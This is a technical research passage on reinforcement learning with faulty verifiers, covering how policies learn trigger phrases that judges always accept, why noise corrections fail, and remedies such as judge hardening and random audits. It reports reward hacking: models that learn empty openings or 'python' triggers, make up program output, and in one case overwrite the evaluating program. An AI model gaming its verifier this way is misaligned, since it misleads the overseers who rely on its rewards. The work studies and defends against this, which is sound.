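The sign of $J$ is by far the cheapest. For the estimate of $J$ to lie two standard errors above zero, a designer needs about

$$m\approx\frac{4\big[\rho_+(1-\rho_+)+\rho_-(1-\rho_-)\big]}{J^2}$$

labelled responses in each class. That is roughly 8 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM, and 31 for the reward model with rates of 0.53 and 0.233 that El Mansouri and colleagues used on programming problems. At rates of 0.4 and 0.5 it is 196. Numbers this small make the approximation rough, and a careful designer would label several times as many.

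A second verifier can also be used to find the sign of $J$. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the covariance of their verdicts is $J_1J_2\,a(1-a)$, so when one is known to be better than chance, a negative covariance means the other is worse than chance. A positive covariance is weaker evidence that the other is better than chance, because shared mistakes can also produce it.

Labels taken from a mixed set of prompts show only whether the verifier is helpful or misleading on average. A verifier that is excellent on algebra and misleading on geometry can pass by a wide margin, so each kind of prompt needs its own few dozen labels, on responses that the policy itself wrote.

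## When errors depend on what the model writes

A verifier that errs at random can have the same false-positive and false-negative rates as one that always accepts a particular kind of wrong response, and a model can learn to write that kind of response.

The verifier accepts response $y$ to a given prompt with probability $q(y)$. If the error rates are constant, $q(y)$ takes only two values, $1-\rho_-$ for correct responses and $\rho_+$ for incorrect ones.

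### The gradient gains a second term

The two rates still exist as averages over the current policy's right and wrong responses. Write each acceptance probability as its class average plus a deviation:

$$q(y)=\rho_++J\,r^*(y)+e(y).$$

By construction, $e(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's right responses and also over its wrong ones. Multiplying by the score function and averaging removes the constant $\rho_+$ and leaves

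$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,s(y)]=J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]+\mathbb{E}[e(y)\,s(y)].$$

The first term is the clean gradient scaled by $J$. With $a$ for the policy's accuracy, the second is

$$a\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,s\mid r^*=1)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,s\mid r^*=0).$$

Cai and colleagues give this decomposition in an appendix for their forward weight, which is the verdict minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so uncorrected training has the same residual. The backward correction multiplies both terms by $1/J$, so neither correction changes the size of the residual relative to the clean gradient.

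The residual is zero if $q(y)$ is constant within each class, or if its deviations are uncorrelated with every direction in which the parameters can move. Flips chosen by hashing a long response nearly meet the second condition, but errors that depend on the layout or opening words of a response do not.

A residual among right responses is often harmless, since it only trains the model to write right answers in a form the verifier recognizes. The covariance among wrong responses is dangerous because it moves probability towards the ones the verifier accepts.

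Cai and colleagues tested their corrections with errors that depended on the format of the response. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong responses regardless of format. It rejected 5% of correct responses in safe formats and 45% of those in risky ones, such as decimals or answers outside the expected box. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

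Those gains must come from the changed baseline, scale or normalization, because the corrected and uncorrected updates contain the residual in the same proportion. The test was also mild. Even the correct responses that the verifier accepted least often were accepted 55% of the time, far more often than any wrong response, so the model could not raise its expected reward by answering wrongly.

### A wrong response that the verifier always accepts

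This pattern breaks if the verifier always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, the trigger. Suppose it accepts correct answers 90% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time, and the policy writes the trigger in 1% of responses at the start of training.

| Kind of response | Share at the start | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary wrong | 0.49 | 0.05 |
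| Trigger | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The false-positive rate is $(0.49\times0.05+0.01\times1)/0.5=0.069$ and the false-negative rate is 0.1, so $J=0.83$, which is higher than for most of the verifiers in the experiments above.

The expected verdict is the average of $q(y)$ over the policy's responses, so it is highest when the policy writes only the response that the verifier is most likely to accept. That response is correct if some right response is more likely to be accepted than every wrong one, and incorrect if some wrong response is more likely to be accepted than every right one. Here a policy that always writes the trigger has an expected verdict of 1, and a policy that is always right has 0.9. This comparison does not depend on $J$.

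If the verifier accepted every correct answer as well as every trigger, both would earn the same reward, and the outcome would depend on which the policy wrote more often at the start.

A trigger that the verifier accepts less often than correct answers can still earn more reward than trying to solve the prompts, if the model cannot solve enough of them. Suppose the model's parameters allow it to solve at most 60% of the prompts, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Without the trigger, the model's expected verdict is at most $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.05=0.56$, so a trigger that works on every prompt earns more if the verifier accepts it more than 56% of the time.

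### Why no constant-rate correction repairs this

With $v_1$ for an acceptance and $v_0$ for a rejection, as before, the expected corrected reward of a response is

$$v_0+(v_1-v_0)\,q(y),$$

which rises with $q(y)$ whenever $v_1>v_0$, so the response with the highest acceptance probability also has the highest corrected reward. That is the whole proof. It covers the backward and forward corrections for every estimate of the rates with $\hat J>0$, including perfectly accurate ones.

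| Kind of response | Average verdict | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary wrong | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.85 |
| Trigger | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.10 |

The backward correction gives the policy's wrong responses a mean reward of zero, as intended, but that mean combines rewards slightly below zero for ordinary wrong answers with a reward of 1.12 for the trigger.

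Choosing $v_1<v_0$ reverses the order, and then the verifier's most rejected responses, the ordinary wrong answers, earn the most.

Measuring separate rates for responses that contain the trigger does not help much either. If the verifier accepts all of them, right or wrong, then $\rho_+=1$, $\rho_-=0$ and $J=0$ for that group, so the formula divides by zero. The verdicts on those responses give no information about which are correct, so the designer has to ignore the verdicts or judge the responses some other way.

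The KL penalty lowers final accuracy when errors are random, but here it gives some protection against triggers. With mean-centred rewards, the ratio of triggers to correct answers starts at 0.02 and, at the penalized optimum, ends at $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times that value. Triggers end up as 20% of responses at $\beta=0.04$ and 99.8% at $\beta=0.01$, and they are as common as correct answers at about $\beta=0.026$. The backward correction weakens this protection because it scales the rewards by $1/J$. At $\beta=0.04$, it raises the final share of triggers from 20% to 29%.

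### Why a rare trigger can take a long time to spread

The trigger has the highest reward from the first step, yet it may remain rare for most of a training run. Rad and colleagues describe how the shares of different kinds of response change when each kind has its own adjustable log-probability, or logit. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the logit of kind $i$ changes at the rate

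$$\eta\,p_i\,(q_i-q),$$

where $p_i$ is its share, $q_i$ its acceptance probability and $q$ the average over the policy. The factor $p_i$ is there because the policy has to write a response before training can reinforce it.

In the example, with rates in units of $\eta$, the correct answers' logit initially rises at 0.208 and the ordinary wrong answers' logit falls at 0.213. The trigger's logit rises at only 0.005, about a fortieth as fast as the correct answers'. This rate is the sum of −0.004 from the scaled clean gradient and +0.009 from the covariance term.

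Since the correct answers' logit grows so much faster, the trigger loses ground at first. Integrating the equations gives this path:

| Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trigger | Measured $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 89.4% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.79 |
| 98.8% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.68 |

GRPO follows the same path at a different speed. The trigger begins to gain on correct answers only when ordinary wrong answers are less than a quarter as common as triggers. From then on, the trigger competes mainly with correct answers. Its advantage over them is 0.1, while correct answers had an advantage of 0.85 over ordinary wrong ones.

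Without standardization, once the ordinary wrong answers are gone, a trigger needs 8.5 times as many updates to grow from 1% to 50% of responses as correct answers need to grow from 50% to 99% against ordinary wrong answers. A trigger that starts at 0.1% needs about nine times as many updates as one that starts at 1%.

These times are probably far too long for a neural network. The model behind them treats each prompt separately, but one phrase can work on every prompt, and a network needs to learn it only once. How soon a trigger spreads also depends on chance. A trigger with a 1% share turns up in about 8% of groups of eight. One with a share of 1 in 10,000 turns up about once in twenty steps of 512 responses, and a run can end before the policy has written it often enough for reinforcement to build up. On prompts where the verifier rejects all the other responses, a single response with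 the trigger gets GRPO's largest advantage, so hard prompts should spread it fastest. A long stretch of rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has no trigger.

### The measured rates move with the policy

As the example of $W_1$ and $W_2$ showed, a false-positive rate depends on which wrong responses the policy writes, so it changes during training even if the verifier stays the same. In the table above, $J$ fell from 0.83 to 0.68 even though triggers became rarer, because ordinary wrong answers declined much faster. Once triggers make up more than about 89% of the wrong answers, $J$ is negative, even if the policy is right 99% of the time. When all wrong answers are triggers, $J$ is −0.1.

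When errors depend on the response, even the current sign of $J$ can predict the wrong direction of learning. Suppose a policy writes correct answers 5% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 35% of the time and triggers 60% of the time. Its false-positive rate is 0.65 and $J$ is 0.25, so the sign rule predicts that accuracy will rise. But in the same equations accuracy falls, because the $J$ term raises it at a rate of 0.0009 and the covariance term lowers it at 0.0026, in units of $\eta$.

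Re-estimating the rates during training does not fix the backward correction. The corrected reward of a trigger is $(1-\rho_+)/J=1+\rho_-/J$, while correct answers always average 1. The trigger's reward is 1.12 at $J=0.83$, 1.33 at $J=0.3$ and 2 at $J=0.1$, so the correction rewards triggers more as they become more common. When $J$ reaches −0.1, the formula gives 0 for an acceptance and 10 for a rejection. Triggers then get no reward, but any ordinary wrong answer that appears gets 9.5 on average, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

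There is some evidence of such drift in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model, a learned model that scores individual reasoning steps, that became less accurate during reinforcement learning. They call drift a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, because the main evidence for it comes from a verifier that used no references and was measured outside training.

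### Corrupted rewards in general

Constant error rates may be too strong an assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how weak an assumption can be and still allow learning, for agents that move between states. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes. For a verifier, the state is the prompt together with the response. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which rewards are corrupt.

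Their Theorem 11 shows that if every reward function and every corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore misses in one world whatever reward it earns in the other. The two worlds resemble the pair of channels with opposite signs of $J$ that fit the same training log, except that here the ambiguity can differ from state to state.

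Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that seem generous:

- The designer has made some states safe, meaning free of corruption.
- At most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward.

Even so, Theorem 16 constructs cases in which two idealized agents do almost as badly as possible, with average regret per step approaching $1-1/n$ for $n$ risky states. One agent maximizes observed reward. The other knows that rewards may be corrupt and uses Bayesian reasoning to maximize its expected true reward. The second agent fails because it learns about a state's reward only by being in that state. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best. But the same observations would occur if that state were the worst and the one that looked worst were the best, which requires only two corrupt states.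 A sensible prior over corruptions does not rule this out. A verifier's verdict on a suspicious response is ambiguous in the same way if it is the only evidence about that response.

The result does not apply to what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, in which the agent can observe the reward of one state while it is in another. If at most $m$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time, provided that each state's reward is visible either from a safe state or from more than $2m$ states. In the second case a majority vote must be right, because at most $m$ of the observations can be wrong. Under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret goes to zero (their Theorem 20).

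This carries over only partly to verifiers. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it is asking about, as with a sensor that fails in one room. A trigger phrase is part of the response, so it can mislead every judge that reads the response, wherever and whenever the judging happens. Everitt and colleagues say that misjudgments by a supervisor probably need different assumptions. A majority vote among three verifiers is safe only if the trigger fools at most one of them, but language-model judges share many errors. Labels from someone the phrase does not affect would serve as a safe state.

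Their other approach, a quantilising agent, needs no new data. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than seeking the highest observed reward. If a fraction $f$ of the states is corrupt and high true rewards are common, its average regret is at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$, or about 0.06 when 0.1% of the states are corrupt. They also show that simpler kinds of randomness, such as occasionally taking a random action, give no comparable guarantee.

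For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to sample from the untrained policy and keep the responses that the verifier accepts. In the example, 93% of those are correct, 5% are ordinary wrong answers and 2% are triggers, whereas the policy that maximizes acceptance writes only triggers. However, the result depends on the untrained policy. If that policy solved a prompt only 1% of the time and still wrote triggers 1% of the time, 13% of the accepted responses would be correct.

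### What label-noise theory can recover

The analogous problem in classification is instance-dependent label noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example. Without further assumptions, it is impossible to recover the true labels, because each example $x$ has one observable quantity, the probability of a noisy label of 1, and three unknowns: its two error rates and the probability $\mu(x)$ that its true label is 1.

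Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Noise*, show that some variation does no harm. Suppose the error rate $\rho(x)$ differs between examples but, for any one example, is the same whichever label is true. The probability of a noisy label of 1, minus one half, is then

$$\big(1-2\rho(x)\big)\big(\mu(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

If $\rho(x)$ is always below one half, the more probable label is the same with and without noise, so a classifier that predicts noisy labels as accurately as possible also predicts clean ones as accurately as possible.

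A similar condition applies to verifiers. If the error probability is below one half for every response, the verifier accepts each right response more than half the time and each wrong one less than half the time. The response accepted most often is therefore a right one, however much the error rates vary between responses. In the trigger example, the verifier is always wrong about one response, which is enough to break this guarantee.

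Even when all error rates are below one half, the verifier can rank policies wrongly. A policy that always gives a right answer which the verifier accepts 55% of the time scores 0.55. Another policy is right only 60% of the time, but the verifier accepts its right answers 99% of the time and its wrong answers 45% of the time, so it scores 0.77. The same problem arises when classifiers are used to rank examples. To preserve rankings, Menon and colleagues must also assume that noise is highest on the examples whose true label is least certain.

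Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-Dependent Label Noise*, assume only upper limits on the error rates and use them to pick out examples whose true label is certain. The same reasoning applies to verifiers. If a verifier accepts every wrong response with probability at most 0.3, any response it accepts with a higher probability is right. If it accepts every right response with probability at least 0.9, any response it accepts with a lower probability is wrong.

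In the trigger example, the lower limit of 0.9 for correct responses holds and identifies every ordinary wrong answer. But the upper limit for wrong responses is 1, so no acceptance probability can prove a response right, and the method cannot separate correct answers from triggers. If a deterministic checker makes at least one error of each kind, the upper limit for wrong responses is 1 and the lower limit for correct responses is 0, so the method identifies nothing. With other checkers, the designer also has to estimate the acceptance probability $q(y)$, either from repeated verdicts or with a model that predicts them.

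Faulty answer keys can produce this worst case without any trigger phrase. Gupta and Joshi also report training results from the study mentioned earlier that built faulty labels from a model's own wrong answers. On a prompt with such a label, the checker always accepts one of the model's own mistakes and always rejects the right answer, so the constant-rate argument above applies directly. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction failed even when it used the true noise rates.

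## Experiments with errors that a model can learn to trigger, and the remedies tried

In theory, a verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong response can ruin training even if $J$ starts close to 1. Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

### Arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the experimenters knew the true reward of every response. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of single attempts on 500 fresh problems that were correct.

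| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
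| Rejected right answers that lacked the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's score fell by 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. This drop fits the theory, in which false negatives slow the final stage of learning most, but Qwen had no similar drop.

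Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. Accuracy then rose in both models, though later than in the clean run.

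Systematic false positives were far more damaging. A verifier that accepted answers near the true value was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. It then accepted all four answers in nearly every group, so the model learned nothing from those groups and its accuracy stalled. Some of the gain before the stall may reflect less random output rather than better arithmetic, since the untrained Qwen model already solves 53.3% of the problems when sampled less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

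Egashira and colleagues also tried a stricter version of this verifier, which accepted only the half of the tolerance interval above the true value, or only the half below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided interval pushes the model towards over- or underestimating. A model that cannot calculate exactly has the best chance of being accepted if it aims for the middle of the interval, which is the true value when the interval is symmetric but a wrong value when it is one-sided.

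The two trigger words had different effects because the models wrote different things with them. The models put "Certainly", a polite opening, before ordinary, mostly correct working. "Python" led them to write a program and then make up its output. In the example above, the model reported −33.054, while the right answer is 79.637. The verifier accepts any response containing the trigger, right or wrong, so accuracy depends on what else the model writes.

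A verifier's initial error rates were a poor guide to the result of training. Qwen reached 82.2% with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random ($J$ = 0.5), but ended at 0.6% with the "python" verifier, whose false-positive rate was very low at the start.

The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, with Dr. GRPO in place of DAPO, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps. It held only partly in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the worst trigger had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which caused only a plateau in the other models, made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%.

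### Which triggers spread

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain the trigger, and let $A^*$ be the GRPO advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than the others. They measured $C(t)$ and the frequency of many three-token phrases in 10,240 responses by the untrained model. Then they ran about 60 training runs, each with a different trigger phrase that had appeared in between 5% and 15% of those responses. Four runs illustrate the result.

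| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers until the verifier accepted nearly everything, and accuracy plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared because correct answers spread faster.

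The four runs do not support Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. As the product falls from 0.033 to −0.017, the final reward rises from 0.68 to 0.89 and then drops to 0.02. Treating the two factors separately, as Egashira and colleagues do, fits the runs better.

The effect also depends on how often the trigger works. When "python" triggered a false acceptance 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but recovered after about step 100, ending below the clean run. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than clean training. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage is computed from the true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely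 reason is that the verifier always accepted right answers, so a right answer now earned more reward on average than the trigger. The trigger still earned more than trying to solve the problem while the model solved only a fifth of the problems, but at 50% the models became accurate enough to reverse this before use of the trigger spread.

### Triggers in real verifiers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that nobody had planted. It emerged during training with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", but the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

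Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five question sets. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average acceptance of empty responses | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
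| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (a judge trained for this task) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 90.9% of the GSM8K problems. A designer who had estimated its error rates only on ordinary responses would have thought it reliable.

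Whether a model finds such a trigger depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu trained a model with GRPO against a yes-or-no judge. On MATH, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, three runs in a row will succeed one time in eight, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that a judge is safe.

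Rule-based checkers can also have errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. Models learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and the checker's reward diverged from the true reward at about step 250. In another experiment, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems.

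Models do not learn to exploit every faulty verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, leaky software tests, which accepted some wrong programs, raised the training reward by 8.37 points and held-out accuracy by 0.20. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the model did not learn to produce wrong programs that would pass.

### Wrong answer keys and unusual formats

Some errors depend on the prompt or the response but have no trigger that works everywhere. The evidence on whether corrections help with these errors looks contradictory.

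Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers replaced the correct answer keys. Another research group had found that a model trained on the same data did nearly as well as one trained on correct keys. But when Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys, 8 were right. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and removed the keys that matched, which left 12,769 problems.

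The model trained on these wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for any response that put an answer in a box. The verifier gave 149% more reward with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to write the answers in the wrong keys. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

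They then made half of the keys wrong and tried five improved algorithms, including the forward correction with the true error rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. The result was similar with natural mistakes. Zhu and Kang found and corrected 372 faulty examples among 600 from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points.

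In the format-dependent test by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, both corrections raised average accuracy from 17.6% to more than 31%, and the probability of solving a problem in at least one of eight attempts from 35.4% to about 43%.

The two experiments differ in whether the verifier rewards right answers more than wrong ones on each prompt. Cai and colleagues' verifier rewarded right answers more whatever their format, so the most accurate policy still received the highest reward, and any improvement to training could raise accuracy.

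A wrong key reverses the preference. Suppose half of the keys are wrong, each matches 30% of the model's wrong answers to its prompt, and the model is equally accurate on both halves. On prompts with correct keys, $J$ is 1. On the others, the false-negative rate is 1, the false-positive rate is 0.3 and $J$ is −0.3. Overall, the error rates are 0.5 and 0.15, so $J$ is 0.35, which looks like a mediocre but usable verifier. Given the true rate of 0.5, the forward correction assigns a weight of 0.5 to accepted answers and −0.5 to rejected ones. On every prompt with a wrong key, it therefore rewards wrong answers that match the key and penalizes right ones. With separate rates for each prompt, a designer could find the misleading keys, but could then fix or delete them instead of correcting for them.

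Cai and colleagues' result is still weak evidence for the corrections. Uncorrected training lowered the model's accuracy, although the theory predicts slow improvement for a verifier with $J$ between 0.35 and 0.75. The corrected runs did about as well as the same model trained with a rule-based checker and no injected errors (31.6%). This fits the earlier conclusion that the gains came from a change of baseline, scale or normalization.

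### Error rates that change as the model improves

The verifier mentioned earlier, whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generators got stronger, judged answers without a reference. A rejection rate of 0.17 means a false-positive rate of 0.83, so its $J$ would be negative if it also rejected more than 17% of right answers. The measurements compared different models outside training, so they show that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, but they don't show that a model would learn to make such mistakes during training.

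In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false-positive rate of the near-miss verifier rose to nearly 1 during training, while the false-negative rate of the verifier that rejected English fell steeply. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical questions in which a judge checked responses against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend.

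### Hardening the judge

One remedy is to train the judge to reject known triggers. Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 labelled examples used to train Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", and labelled them all as wrong. The resulting seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not become stricter with everything.

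Most of the improvement over general-purpose models came from the original examples, since Multi-sub RM already accepted only 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues also found a simpler defence for mathematics, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the seven-billion-parameter model.

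Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested their hardened judge only on fixed responses, whereas a model in training can search for new triggers. Li, Wu and Liu tested hardening during training by fine-tuning their judge on triggers they had discovered. This reduced average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A fresh search still found triggers that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Using such a trigger would not raise the model's average reward on prompts that it solves more often than the judge accepts the trigger, but it could on very hard prompts.

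### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, learning was mostly delayed instead of stopping at a plateau. With the "python" trigger, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect verifier on half the steps.

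A short calculation suggests why. If the perfect verifier handles a fraction $f$ of the steps, a wrong response with the trigger gets an average reward of $1-f$. A model that solves problems without the trigger gets an average reward equal to its accuracy, so it does better only if its accuracy is above $1-f$. At $f=0.1$ that threshold is 90%, which Qwen did not reach even with clean training. At $f=0.5$ it is 50%. The earlier experiment in which "python" worked only half the time has the same 50% threshold, and it also avoided collapse.

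In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned almost entirely from the steps with the perfect verifier. This makes the method roughly equivalent to slower training with a perfect verifier.

### Random audits

A designer could make better use of the same number of trusted verdicts by spreading them at random over responses and weighting them. For each response, the training program flips a coin that comes up heads with probability $q$ (here the audit probability, not the acceptance rate). If it does, a trusted verifier determines the true reward $r^*$. With $A=1$ for an audited response and $A=0$ otherwise, the program trains on

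$$\hat r=\tilde r+\frac{A}{q}\,(r^*-\tilde r).$$

An unaudited response keeps its verdict. An audited one receives the verdict plus $1/q$ times the verifier's error, which makes up for the errors that went unaudited. At $q=0.1$ the values are:

| Response | Not audited (90%) | Audited (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, rejected | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1 | −9 | 0 |
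| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, fix a response and its verdict, so that only the coin is random. Since $\mathbb{E}[A]=q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid y,\tilde r]=\tilde r+\frac{q}{q}(r^*-\tilde r)=r^*.$$

The proof assumes nothing about when the verifier errs, so errors may depend on the prompt, on a trigger or on the stage of training, and their rates can be unknown. The expected update is the clean gradient because $\mathbb{E}[\hat r\,s(y)]=\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]$. With audits, the corrected reward averages 0 for each wrong response. The backward correction only makes it average 0 over all wrong responses, so a response with a trigger can still get a higher reward than a right answer.

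Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to estimate a population total from a sample by dividing each sampled value by its probability of selection. The audit estimator applies this weighting to the reward of each response. Cai and colleagues already use it when they recheck a tenth of the rejected responses, but only to estimate the false-negative rate. Prediction-powered inference, a related method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many predictions with a few trusted labels that correct the predictions' bias.

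The price is variance. For a fixed response and verdict, the variance of $\hat r$ is $(r^*-\tilde r)^2(1-q)/q$, and the squared difference is 1 if the verifier erred and 0 if it did not. Adding the variance of the true reward gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=a(1-a)+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-q}{q},$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is the share of all verdicts that are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 400 right, the verifier made 140 errors, so $\varepsilon=0.14$. At $q=0.1$ the variance is $0.24+9\times0.14=1.50$, compared with 0.24 for a perfect verifier and 0.48 for the backward correction. If score functions have similar lengths, the audit method therefore needs about three times as many responses as the backward correction for the same precision. When errors really are random, the backward correction is the better choice, and audits would need $q\approx0.37$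 to match it.

The designer could ignore the faulty verifier and replace $\tilde r$ with a constant such as the accuracy $a$, so that only the audits carry information. The variance would then be $a(1-a)/q$, or 2.40 in the example. Using the verdicts gives a lower variance as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $a(1-a)$. This condition can fail when the policy has learned a trigger. For the earlier policy, which is right 5% of the time and writes an always-accepted trigger 60% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.62 and the variance is about 5.6 with the verdicts, compared with 0.48 with audits alone.

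Auditing a tenth of the responses lowers the average reward for a wrong "python" response to 0, whereas using the perfect verifier on every tenth step leaves it at 0.9. In Egashira and colleagues' setup, either method would take 12,800 trusted verdicts over 500 steps.

Several details of training can spoil the guarantee:

- **Standardization.** A single reward of −9 changes the standard deviation of its whole group, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, makes the update biased. Subtracting the mean of the other responses' rewards does no harm.
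- **Clipping.** If clipping limits the effect of a reward of −9 more than that of the nine rewards of 1 it should cancel, a trigger can still pay.
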